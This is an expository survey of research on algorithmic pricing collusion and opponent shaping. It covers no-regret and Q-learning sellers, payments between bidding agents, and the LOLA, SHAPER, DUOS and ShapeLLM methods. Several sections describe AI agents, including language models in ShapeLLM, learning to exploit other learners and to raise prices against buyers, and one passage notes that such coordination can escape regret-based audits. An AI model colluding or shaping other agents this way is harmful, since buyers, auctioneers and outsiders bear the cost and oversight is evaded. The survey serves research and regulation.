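*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other either knows this or learns by trial and error what is profitable. In each round, the two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to produce, to one buyer. The buyer always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, or half from each if their prices are equal, at any price up to 1, so a monopolist would charge 1. The sellers choose from k evenly spaced prices, from 1/k to 1, and each sees the probabilities with which the other chose its price. If they competed only once, the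 price would be at most 2/k, which is close to zero when k is large.

The first seller installs its no-regret algorithm. The second seller draws its price each round from a fixed distribution, so it does not react to the first seller and cannot threaten anyone or punish undercutting.

Against such a rival, each price the first seller could charge wins the sale with a fixed probability. A no-regret algorithm must then choose the price that earns the most against the rival's distribution in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The second seller can work out that price in advance. It is therefore a shaper, because its choice of distribution determines the price that the first seller will learn to charge.

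Both agents gain even if the shaper uses a crude distribution, such as drawing its price uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p then makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is largest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore settles on 1/2, and the shaper makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price. On average, the learner earns 1/4 per round and the shaper earns 1/8. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

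Here the learner earns more than the shaper, and the proof shows that a no-regret learner always gets some of the gain. Suppose the shaper earns c per round on average. It must then charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds, or its average would fall below c. So a learner that always charged c/2 would earn at least c²/8 per round on average, which is the price c/2, times the frequency c/2, times a half in case of ties. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least as well as any fixed price, so it also earns at least c²/8.

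Together, these steps prove the main theorem. If the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm, and the second uses any pricing policy, reactive or not, that earns at least as much as choosing prices uniformly at random, then both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. This fraction does not shrink as the price list gets longer. The same result holds in a smoother market, where the higher-priced seller keeps some of the sales, as long as demand is sensitive enough to price.

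The proof guarantees the randomly pricing shaper only 6/625 of monopoly revenue, just under 1 per cent, and putting that into c²/8 guarantees the learner about one part in 87,000. The calculation with evenly random prices shows that the real figures are far higher, but the theorem alone would allow a price that most buyers would call low. Whether prices come close to the monopoly level depends on how well the shaper chooses its price distribution.

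### How high the price can go

For any number r between 0 and 1, the shaper can draw its price at random so that the chance of a price higher than x is r/x for every x from r up to just under 1. It then charges exactly 1 with probability r. If the learner charges x, it makes the sale with probability r/x, so it earns x · r/x = r on average whichever of these prices it charges.

The shaper does care which of these prices the learner picks, because it only sells when it is the cheaper of the two. It wants the learner's price to be as high as possible. Adding a sliver of extra probability at the top of its distribution makes the highest of these prices slightly better for the learner than the others, and the learner drifts there. The shaper then makes the sale on every draw except the top one. The probability density of its price at x is r/x², so its average revenue is

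∫ from r to 1 of x · (r/x²) dx = r ln(1/r)

This is largest when ln(1/r) = 1, at r = 1/e, or about 0.37. The shaper then earns 1/e as well. The buyer pays what the two sellers earn together, so the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74.

With r set at 1/e, the table below shows what would happen if the learner settled at different prices.

| Learner's price | Chance that the shaper charges more | Learner earns | Shaper earns | Buyer pays on average |
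|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Just under 1 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

No other fixed distribution would earn the shaper more. If the learner's best price earns it r, then for any x the shaper can charge more than x in at most a fraction r/x of the rounds, because otherwise the learner would earn more than r by charging x. The distribution above reaches that limit at every price, and the shaper earns the most when r = 1/e.

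This calculation treats price as continuous. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distribution numerically for lists of up to 200 prices. They found that with k prices each seller earns approximately (k − 1)/(ek), which is 0.364 for 100 prices and approaches 1/e as k grows. They have not proved this formula for every k. With 100 prices, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 was equally good for the learner, and putting slightly more probability on 0.99 led the learner to choose 0.98.

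For the two sellers combined, G is close to +0.74. H is close to −0.74, because the buyer would have paid almost nothing under competition. G and H sum to zero, as in the earlier market with fixed demand. The sellers split the gain evenly, whereas the extortion strategies that researchers have tried on people in the prisoner's dilemma give the shaper the larger share of any gain.

If the learner has no swap regret, the two algorithms are approximately a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing algorithms, so neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to another. The learner can do no better in the long run than to learn the best reply to the other seller's fixed distribution, and other researchers had already shown that the other seller can do no appreciably better against such a learner than to play the best fixed distribution. The economist Joseph Harrington, and later Calvano and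 colleagues, had defined collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment, which they contrasted with high prices that come from a failure to optimise. Here neither seller punishes the other or fails to optimise.

The shaper's regret, though, is about 0.6 per round and never shrinks. The learner charges just under 1 in nearly every round, so in hindsight the shaper could have made every sale by charging slightly less, earning nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37. The shaper is right to accept this regret, because if it had actually cut its price, the learner would have cut its price too.

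### Hartline's objection

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the original paper's mathematics but objects to its title. He calls the outcome non-competitive but not collusive, arguing that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and that here only the shaper behaves non-competitively.

Hartline measures competition by the one-shot benchmark. The shaper departs from it because it optimises over the whole repeated game, taking into account how the learner will adapt. This strategy earns the shaper the most money, but that does not make its behaviour reasonable by the one-shot benchmark. According to Hartline, regulators would need to curtail this kind of optimisation.

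Hartline defends the learner by arguing that sellers use pricing algorithms because they do not know the demand they face, and that any good algorithm must at least learn the best price when demand is stable. The learner in this market observes that a price of x makes the sale with probability r/x. A monopolist whose customers differ in what they will pay could observe the same thing. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart, so a program that did not learn the best price in this market would also fail to learn it for the monopolist. Hartline adds that a reasonable definition of collusion must leave each seller some reasonable way not to collude, and the learner would have none if best responding to stable demand counted as collusion.

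The argument works well for the algorithm but less well for its owner. An owner who discovers why profits are so high, and keeps the program running for that reason, has a choice that the program does not have. Whether that makes the owner complicit would depend on evidence about the owner, not just the algorithm.

Both sides agree that the buyer is harmed, since each seller earns a constant fraction of monopoly revenue at the buyer's expense, while competition would have left the sellers with almost nothing. They disagree about whether this is collusion, and so do the formal definitions discussed earlier. The two sellers have weakly colluded against the buyer by Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, but Sivachandran and Paleja's definition does not count this as collusion, because a seller that never reacts makes no threat.

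The label may still matter for enforcement. A law against agreements would be hard to apply to two sellers when one is only doing ordinary price optimisation. A rule for individual sellers might work better. Hartline and different co-authors had earlier proposed using a seller's swap regret as a sign of collusive behaviour, and the shaper's regret of 0.6 per round would stand out. But a careless seller who sets prices at random would also have high regret. Hartline concludes that a regulator may be unable to distinguish naive sellers from manipulative ones, that both need regulating if prices are to be competitive, and that this may be hard in practice.

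### Payments between bidding algorithms

The shaper with a fixed distribution influences the learner only through the market, but it could also pay the learner. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses what happens when people who use no-regret agents can let those agents pay each other.

The model has two stages. First, each user chooses a payment policy that sets how much their agent pays each of the other agents after a round, depending on what all the agents did in that round. Then the agents play the game many times, and each learns from its payoff in the game plus the payments it receives, minus those it makes. The users care about their long-run average payoff. Nobody outside the game contributes any money.

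Kolumbus and colleagues start with a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. If both players defect, each gets 1/3. If the first defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Without payments, both players' agents learn to defect. If the first player's agent offers to pay the second slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second cooperates, the second gets slightly more than 1/3 by cooperating, even against a defector. The second agent therefore learns to cooperate, while the first keeps defecting. The first player ends up with about 1.67 instead of 1/3, and the second with slightly more than 1/3.

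The same method works for the two sellers who each make 3 or 4 units. Without payments, no-regret agents make 4 each and earn 16 each. Suppose the first seller's agent pays the second's slightly more than 1 whenever the second makes only 3. If the first makes 4, the second now gets 16 by making 4 and just over 16 by making 3 (15 from sales plus the payment), so it learns to make 3. The first agent still does best to make 4, and it keeps nearly 19 of the 20 it earns. Both sellers are better off, but the buyers' surplus falls from 32 to 24.5, so G is +3 and H is −7.5.

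Kolumbus and colleagues prove that equilibrium payments in any two-player game are a Pareto improvement for the two players. Their intuition is that a payment has to suit both players when no third party's behaviour affects either of them. The theorem does not cover outsiders such as the buyers in the market above, who lose more than twice as much as the sellers gain.

Their main application is auctions, such as those for online advertising, where automated bidders can meet thousands or millions of times an hour. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ada values the item at 1 and Ben values it at 0.6. If both bid their true values, Ada wins and pays 0.6, which leaves her a surplus of 0.4.

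Under the model's rules, Ada's agent can pay Ben's a tiny amount whenever Ben's bids zero. If Ada's own bid is below 0.6, her agent also pays the profit Ben could have made by outbidding her, which is 0.6 minus her bid. Bidding zero is then a dominant strategy for Ben's agent, meaning that it is the best choice whatever Ada bids, because the payment always exceeds what any other bid could earn. Ada's agent learns to bid 0.6 or more, since lower bids only increase what it has to pay. Ada then wins every round at a price of zero and keeps nearly the whole value of 1. Ben receives a tiny payment and the auctioneer receives nothing.

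In this example, the bidders' gain of 0.6 is exactly what the auctioneer loses. Ada still gets the item, so total surplus stays the same. Ben's share of the gain is negligible, but a no-regret learner will give up a bid that never wins in exchange for any reward, however small.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that using no payments is never an equilibrium in a second-price auction, so bidders always have an incentive to use them. They also show that bidders may capture almost all the value in an equilibrium with payments, in which case the auctioneer's revenue vanishes as the number of rounds grows. These results hold for any number of bidders, provided no two have the same valuation.

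In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, and buying off the competition costs more. Ada can no longer bid high to deter Ben without also paying a high price. If she bids 0.1, Ben could win by bidding slightly more and make nearly 0.5, so she would have to pay him about 0.5 to stay out. Kolumbus and colleagues find that bidders still have an incentive to use payments, however many bidders there are, if their agents are mean-based, meaning that they almost never choose an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. With two bidders, the auctioneer's revenue in equilibrium is low but not zero.

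Beyond auctions, they show that in a wide range of games at least one player gains by introducing payments. In some of these games, one agent's payments can steer the group to the highest possible combined payoff while benefiting its user. In symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, every equilibrium with payments gives the two players at least half of the best possible total, while there is no such minimum without payments. These results count only the players' payoffs, so in an auction between bidders' agents they leave out the auctioneer's.

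The model assumes that users know the game and keep their payment policies fixed until the agents have finished learning. It leaves out how users would reach an equilibrium. This may matter less in practice, because even one user who tries a modest payment can gain from it. The agents also need a way to pay each other, and Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain platforms, which would let agents trade without the auctioneer.

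### When learning sellers end up competing

These results do not mean that learning algorithms generally raise prices. If both sellers have no swap regret, their prices converge to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two mean-based sellers in the market where the cheaper one takes every sale. Their upper bound on how long this takes contains a factor of 20 to the power of 60, or about 10⁷⁸, with only 20 prices on the list, but simulations of such algorithms reach competitive prices much sooner.

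A guarantee of no ordinary regret does not prevent high prices, even when both sellers have it. In the cycle of 1, 2 and 3 above, neither seller had any ordinary regret, although they never undercut each other. The same can happen at much higher prices. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price as each other, and that price varies from round to round according to the distribution derived above, with r equal to 1/e. The average price is 0.74, so each earns 0.37 on average. No fixed price would have earned either of them more, so neither has any ordinary regret. They do have swap regret, because in almost every round either could have nearly doubled its sales by charging slightly less.

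A program can behave like this and still be a no-regret algorithm. It follows the shared sequence of prices as long as its rival does, and switches to a standard no-regret method if the rival deviates. The two programs need some prior coordination, but an auditor who measured only their regret would not detect it.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove a counterexample of this kind for the smoother market that Calvano and colleagues used, simplified so that customers never leave. In this market, some regret-minimising agents reach arbitrarily high prices when they play each other, even though the competitive price is finite.

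They then look for a property that does rule this out. An action is empirically dominated if one particular other action would have earned strictly more in all but a tiny share of the rounds so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never choose such actions. This is a modest requirement that mean-based learners and all learners with no swap regret meet. Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate also meets it, though it is not mean-based. A domination-avoiding method still qualifies if it keeps a separate record for each of finitely many situations, such as each possible last price of its rival.

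Repeated elimination deletes any price that is worse than some other price whatever the rival does, then does the same with the prices that remain. Nisan and Zerah's main theorem shows that when every player is domination-avoiding, they almost never choose an action that this process would delete. In the smoother pricing market, the process leaves only prices close to the competitive price.

Suppose each seller has a cost of 1, prices range from 1 to 2, customers never leave, and demand is sensitive enough to make the competitive price 1.50. The best reply to a rival who charges 2 is about 1.80. The best reply falls as the rival's price falls, so 1.80 is better than any higher price, whatever the rival charges. The best reply to a rival who charges 1 is about 1.32, so 1.32 is better than any lower price. Once prices are limited to between 1.32 and 1.80, the same reasoning narrows the range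 to 1.42–1.67, then to 1.46–1.59, and so on towards 1.50. If the two agents choose from a finite list of prices, they end up within two steps of the competitive price in nearly all rounds.

In Nisan and Zerah's simulations of this market, two standard no-regret methods converged to competitive prices, but Q-learning, the method Calvano and colleagues used, did not. Q-learning agents value what happens after the current round, so they can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and avoid it even when it would earn more in the short run. They also remember the last prices, but memory alone does not explain the difference, because domination-avoiding agents can have it too. The main limitation of the result, according to Nisan and Zerah, is that sufficiently clever agents will not be domination-avoiding.

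Each guarantee of competitive prices also needs both sellers to comply.

| First seller | Second seller | Resulting prices |
|---|---|---|
| No swap regret | No swap regret | Competitive |
| Mean-based | Mean-based | Competitive |
| Domination-avoiding | Domination-avoiding | Competitive |
| No regret | No regret | Competitive or high, depending on the algorithms |
| No regret, with or without swap regret | Best fixed price distribution | High, about 0.74 of the monopoly price |

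A seller with a fixed price distribution is not domination-avoiding. In the market where its rival charges just under 1, the seller charges 1 in 37 per cent of rounds, although many lower prices would have earned more in nearly every round. The theorem therefore does not apply to this seller, whatever its rival does.

One seller's compliance also gives the other a reason not to comply. If the first seller commits to an algorithm with no swap regret, a second seller that uses the same kind of algorithm earns almost nothing. If the second instead draws its prices from the best fixed distribution, it earns 0.37 per round. The first seller's profit rises by the same amount, so it has no reason to object. An auditor who examined only the first seller would find no swap regret.

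## Tests of opponent-shaping algorithms and what they score

An opponent-shaping algorithm has to learn its strategy, unlike the shaper in the proofs above, whose strategy a mathematician works out in advance. Researchers test such algorithms on small repeated games, mostly with two players.

### LOLA's update, term by term

Opponent shaping began with the LOLA algorithm, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) and presented at a conference in 2018. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The first agent's probabilities are θ₁ and the second's are θ₂. The long-run payoffs V₁ and V₂ each depend on both θ₁ and θ₂.

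A naive learner adjusts its own probabilities in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest, as if the other agent's would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead maximises the payoff it will get after the other agent has taken one such learning step. This gives the update

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

where δ is the size of the agent's own step and η is the size of the step it expects from the other.

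The first term is the naive learner's step. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the first agent would gain if the second behaved differently. The last factor measures how a change in the first agent's behaviour alters what the second would profit from learning. Their product pushes the first agent towards behaviour that teaches the second to do what benefits the first.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The learner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds. The shaper copies the learner's last move with probability r and otherwise defects, so it cooperates in a fraction ry. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so the long-run averages are

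V₁ = 1 + 3y − ry and V₂ = 1 + 3ry − y

Let r and y both be 0.5, and let η be 0.1. The first term is −y, or −0.5, because copying less means cooperating less, which raises the agent's payoff if the learner's behaviour is fixed. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂y is 3 − r, or 2.5, and the last factor is 3, because copying makes cooperation more rewarding for the learner. The second term is therefore 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The sum is +0.25, so the LOLA agent copies more often, whereas a naive learner in its place would copy less.

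The same formula can lead to exploitation. With r still at 0.5, the sum turns negative once the learner cooperates in more than three quarters of rounds, and the shaper starts to copy less. Both agents' updates are zero when r is one third and y is 0.8. There, the shaper averages 3.13 and the learner averages 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

If the two agents were sellers, the buyers' surplus would also depend on θ₁ and θ₂. The formula omits that surplus, so LOLA shapes the other seller's learning without accounting for whether this helps or harms buyers.

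### What LOLA scored

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In 81 per cent of cases the LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

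A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. In the same comparison, two naive learners playing each other scored −1.99 each, so shaping left both agents better off, though the shaper gained more.

The researchers also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

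LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs to know or estimate the other agent's parameters. With estimates, the share of own-colour coins dropped to about 60 per cent. LOLA also assumes the other agent is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a consistent version, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes LOLA's failures in some games to agents that press ahead, expecting the other to give way.

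### Treating a learning run as one episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for access to the other agent's internals. It places the repeated game inside a larger meta-game, where each move is the choice of a strategy for a whole episode of the repeated game. The shaper's reward for that move is what it earned in the episode. The other agent then learns from the episode in its usual way, and the shaper chooses its next strategy.

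In the prisoner's dilemma, one run of the meta-game covers 100 updates by each agent. Standard trial-and-error learning finds the sequence of strategies that earns the shaper the most over the whole run, without needing a formula for how the other agent learns. The shaper can accept lower payoffs early if that teaches the other agent to act in ways that earn the shaper more later.

Against naive learners, the method learned a known strategy called zero-determinant extortion, which links the two players' payoffs so that the extortioner takes the larger share of any gain. The learner still does best by cooperating. To train two shapers together, Lu and colleagues first paired each with naive learners, then gradually replaced the learners with the other shaper. The two shapers learned to cooperate.

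A later method, SHAPER, combines the shaper's two levels in one neural network with a memory that carries over between episodes. The SHAPER paper, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), notes in its ethics statement that shaping has tended to produce more "prosocial" solutions, but that one can imagine uses that harm society.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues call their version for language models ShapeLLM. Both agents start as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each answers with a single token that stands for a move. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, run in five parallel copies. The learner updates after every episode, and its prompt contains only the rules and the last round's moves. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total payoff over all five episodes. Its prompt also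 includes a running count of each combination of moves, which it can use to track how the learner is changing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. Over three phases of training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and then reduced it almost to nothing. Shapers also succeeded against learners that were initially less likely to cooperate, although they had to offer cooperation for longer first.

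The other games gave similar results. In chicken, each player prefers to drive straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each, because some runs favoured one player and some the other. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper scored 2.98 and the learner 1.01. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the shaper won nearly every round.

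The researchers also gave one player a longer record of past moves without training it as a shaper, but this did not reproduce the effect. They conclude that a shaper has to observe the other player's learning across episodes and respond to it.

Adding up the two players' scores can make exploitation look like progress. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total rose from 2.00 to 4.06, although the learner lost nine tenths of its payoff. To get mutual cooperation, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. They had considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but found that this favoured an outcome where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

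### Methods from 2026

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a computer search for the learning rule. Their method, DUOS, uses a neural network that takes an agent's own record of a match as input and outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained the network to maximise the agent's own payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. In the first stage, 40 per cent of the opponents were copies of DUOS and 40 per cent were naive learners. The rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

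In a prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds against DUOS, which cooperated in 16.4 per cent. In a replay with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. So the learner cooperated because DUOS changed its own behaviour over time, which is good evidence of shaping. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4 per cent of rounds.

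DUOS competed against established methods in tournaments in five games. Each method's score was its own average reward across all its opponents. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma even though it lost six of its eight head-to-head matches, because two players who cooperate earn 3 each, more than a player who wins a match 2.10 to 1.30. It also had the best average across the five games when scores in each game were rescaled from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. In the Coin Game, however, its rule turned out to be almost identical to ordinary learning.

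*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes a method that acts on other agents' beliefs rather than directly on their strategies. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games but was less reliable in richer games with hidden roles.

### Who counts in "collective welfare"

Foerster and colleagues give the sum of all the agents' rewards as an example of how to measure social welfare. Lu and colleagues call mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma "the globally worst outcome", and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the cooperation that LOLA agents reach as "socially optimal". Garcia Segura and colleagues write of "collective welfare" and "globally beneficial" outcomes. These phrases all refer to the players in the game, and they are accurate for the games as the researchers define them because nobody else has a payoff.

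Adding players does not necessarily add outsiders. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended shaping to groups of three, four and five. They tested LOLA and SHAPER on four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting and gains 2 for every other player who cooperates.
- In snowdrift, those who shovel share a fixed cost, and everyone benefits if at least one person shovels.
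- In the tragedy of the commons, everyone benefits if enough players pay a cost.
- In the stag hunt, at least half of the players must join the hunt for it to succeed.

"Global welfare" is again the players' combined result. Groups with one shaper and the rest naive learners often had higher welfare than groups of naive learners alone, but the advantage shrank as the group grew. SHAPER exploited the others in every three-player game but had more trouble in larger groups, especially when success needed a majority. Difficulty also depends on the share of players who must contribute. In the tragedy of the commons, the four-player and five-player versions both needed three contributors. Players choosing at random reach that number 31 per cent of the time in a group of four and 50 per cent in a group of five.

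In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. Beyond that, the shapers exploited the remaining learners too heavily. In snowdrift, more shapers raised welfare because they coordinated on which naive learner would be left to shovel. In the other two games, extra shapers did not help.

Global welfare can rise in the prisoner's dilemma even when one player loses. Suppose three players are all defecting, and two of them then get the third to cooperate while they keep defecting. Each of the two gains 2 and the third loses 1, so global welfare rises by 3.

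Every player in *Leading the Pack* chooses moves and receives payoffs, so the exploited player is still not a bystander. The snowdrift game includes no one like the postman who uses the cleared drive.

### The closest tests to a measure of outsiders' welfare

No published test of an opponent-shaping algorithm seems to have measured the payoff of an outsider who takes no part in the game. Such a test could still exist, because the machine-learning literature is large and economists may have run one under another name.

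*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* comes close. Its simulation has five companies and three investors over a century of climate change. Companies can spend money on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them. The simulator's default settings produced hardly any conflict between private and collective interests, so the researchers made this spending 70 times as effective.

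In one simulated market, agents trained with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. They also spent much less on reducing climate risk, yet the risk at the end of the simulation was the same. That risk would matter to millions of people outside the market, but the simulation counts it only through the companies' losses. The final figure also doesn't show how much risk people would have faced earlier, which may have differed because the shapers spent money only at critical moments.

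Pricing research measures buyers' welfare, but usually in markets without shapers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports consumer surplus for every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a simulated market. It also tests a pricing rule called P-R-1 against slower learners. This resembles a test of shaping, although the stated aim is to measure whether the rule can earn more at the learners' expense.

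### Adding buyers to a published result

The comparison below uses LOLA's published scores to illustrate what such a test might find. It assumes that the two sellers, who each make 3 or 4 units, behave like Foerster and colleagues' agents, with 3 units as cooperation. It is not an experimental result.

In the prisoner's dilemma used to test LOLA, a player's average score is −2 plus twice the other player's cooperation rate minus its own cooperation rate, so the two players' scores determine how often each cooperated. The scores imply that two naive learners, averaging −1.99 each, cooperated in about 1 per cent of rounds, and that two LOLA agents, averaging −1.04 each, cooperated in about 96 per cent. In the mixed pair, the LOLA agent cooperated in about 55 per cent of rounds and the naive learner in about 63 per cent.

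| Pair | Published scores | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 and −1.99 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 63.9 |
| LOLA agent and naive learner | −1.28 and −1.54 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 58.3 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 and −1.04 | 35.9 | 18.5 | 54.4 |

The profit and buyers' surplus figures in the middle row could be off by about 0.4, because one cannot tell from the scores how often the two agents cooperated in the same round.

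Two LOLA agents do best and two naive learners do worst on the published scores, but the order is reversed for total surplus. When two LOLA agents replace two naive learners, the sellers gain 3.8 and the buyers lose 13.4.

The sellers' incentives resemble those in LOLA's game. In both, a player gains as much by defecting against a cooperator as by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. But a seller loses relatively less when the other defects, so LOLA agents trained on the sellers' profits might cooperate at different rates. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) also models price competition between learning algorithms as a prisoner's dilemma. It finds that firms can keep prices high for a long time even with algorithms that are certain to eventually compete.

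When the supplier and retailer choose their margins, the same switch from naive learners to LOLA agents would raise buyers' surplus from 8.1 to 17.6.

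## Simulated markets with reinforcement-learning sellers

Economists who simulate pricing algorithms have mostly used Q-learning, as Calvano and colleagues did. Q-learning is older and simpler than LOLA and involves no deliberate shaping. Because the researcher sets the demand in these simulations, it is possible to calculate how much buyers lose.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the total profit from charging price a in situation s and then always choosing the price with the highest entry, with profits from later rounds counting for less.

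In each round, the program does three things:

1. It finds the row for the current situation and charges the price with the highest entry, or occasionally a random price.
2. It observes its profit, r, and the new situation, s′.
3. It corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · (highest entry in row s′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and δ is the weight on the next round. Calvano and colleagues' main settings were α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the highest entry in the new row is 5.20. The bracket is then 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 − 5.00 = 0.24, and the entry rises by 0.15 × 0.24 to 5.036.

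The program charges many random prices early in training and almost none at the end. In each round, it corrects only the entry for the price it charged, so it learns nothing about the other prices. Its estimates can also go out of date, because the rival is learning too.

### The standard market

Each of the two sellers has a unit cost of 1. Demand follows the logit formula, in which the first seller's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

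q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 represents the quality of the products, the 0.25 represents how different they seem to buyers, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 15 prices run from 1.43, just below the competitive benchmark, to 1.97, just above the joint-profit benchmark.

The table applies the formula to three prices. The middle column uses 1.775, the average price Q-learners reached in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), a large replication of the original experiment.

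| Both sellers charge | 1.473 (competitive) | 1.775 (trained Q-learners) | 1.925 (joint-profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit, both together | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.715 | 0.445 | 0.327 |
| Total surplus | 1.161 | 1.089 | 1.002 |
| Share of demand that goes unserved | 6% | 17% | 27% |

Compared with competition, the trained programs gain about 0.20 and the buyers lose about 0.27. The price of 1.775 is two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price, but at that price the sellers earn 86 per cent of the extra profit they would make at the joint-profit price. Some papers calculate the collusion index from prices and others from profits, and in this market the price-based index is lower for the same behaviour.

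### Punishment, or a path back to the same price

Calvano and colleagues produced the brief price war described earlier by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which would make the high price resemble a cartel's. Other economists suspect that the high price is a side effect of how Q-learners explore, and that the programs stop experimenting before they learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

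Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the two explanations on 1,024 pairs. They trained each pair for two million rounds, then switched off learning and random prices and studied the fixed strategies. The forced price cut gave the same result as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs, the rival dropped its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, much as it did when the other program cut its price. This makes the response look less like a defence against undercutting. It does not rule out a threat, because a strategy can punish any departure from an agreed price.

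The return to the old price also revealed little. Once learning stops, each program's next price depends only on the last two prices, so from any of the 225 situations the market follows a fixed path into a repeating pattern. In 914 pairs, every path led to the same pattern, so those pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

To test whether the programs could respond to a real threat, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with scripted opponents. One opponent charged a high price until its rival undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four rounds and permanently lost the high price. Against nine scripted opponents, the programs' average price index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 against their training partners. The researchers also wrote punishing strategies by hand in a table of the same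 size, and these worked as intended, so the table format was not the obstacle.

Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. The average gain in that round was 0.035, and the later loss was 0.208. But a program need not return to its old strategy after one cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each program's most profitable plan against its rival's fixed strategy, and on average it earned 17.5 per cent more than the program actually did. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. They conclude that the high prices last because neither program tries the profitable deviations.

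The 17.5 per cent gain applies against a rival that has stopped learning, and a rival that kept learning might respond and wipe it out. The figure also depends on training. When the researchers trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had reported only that about half of their pairs reached an equilibrium along the path they normally followed, and that few had strategies that would remain an equilibrium after any deviation.

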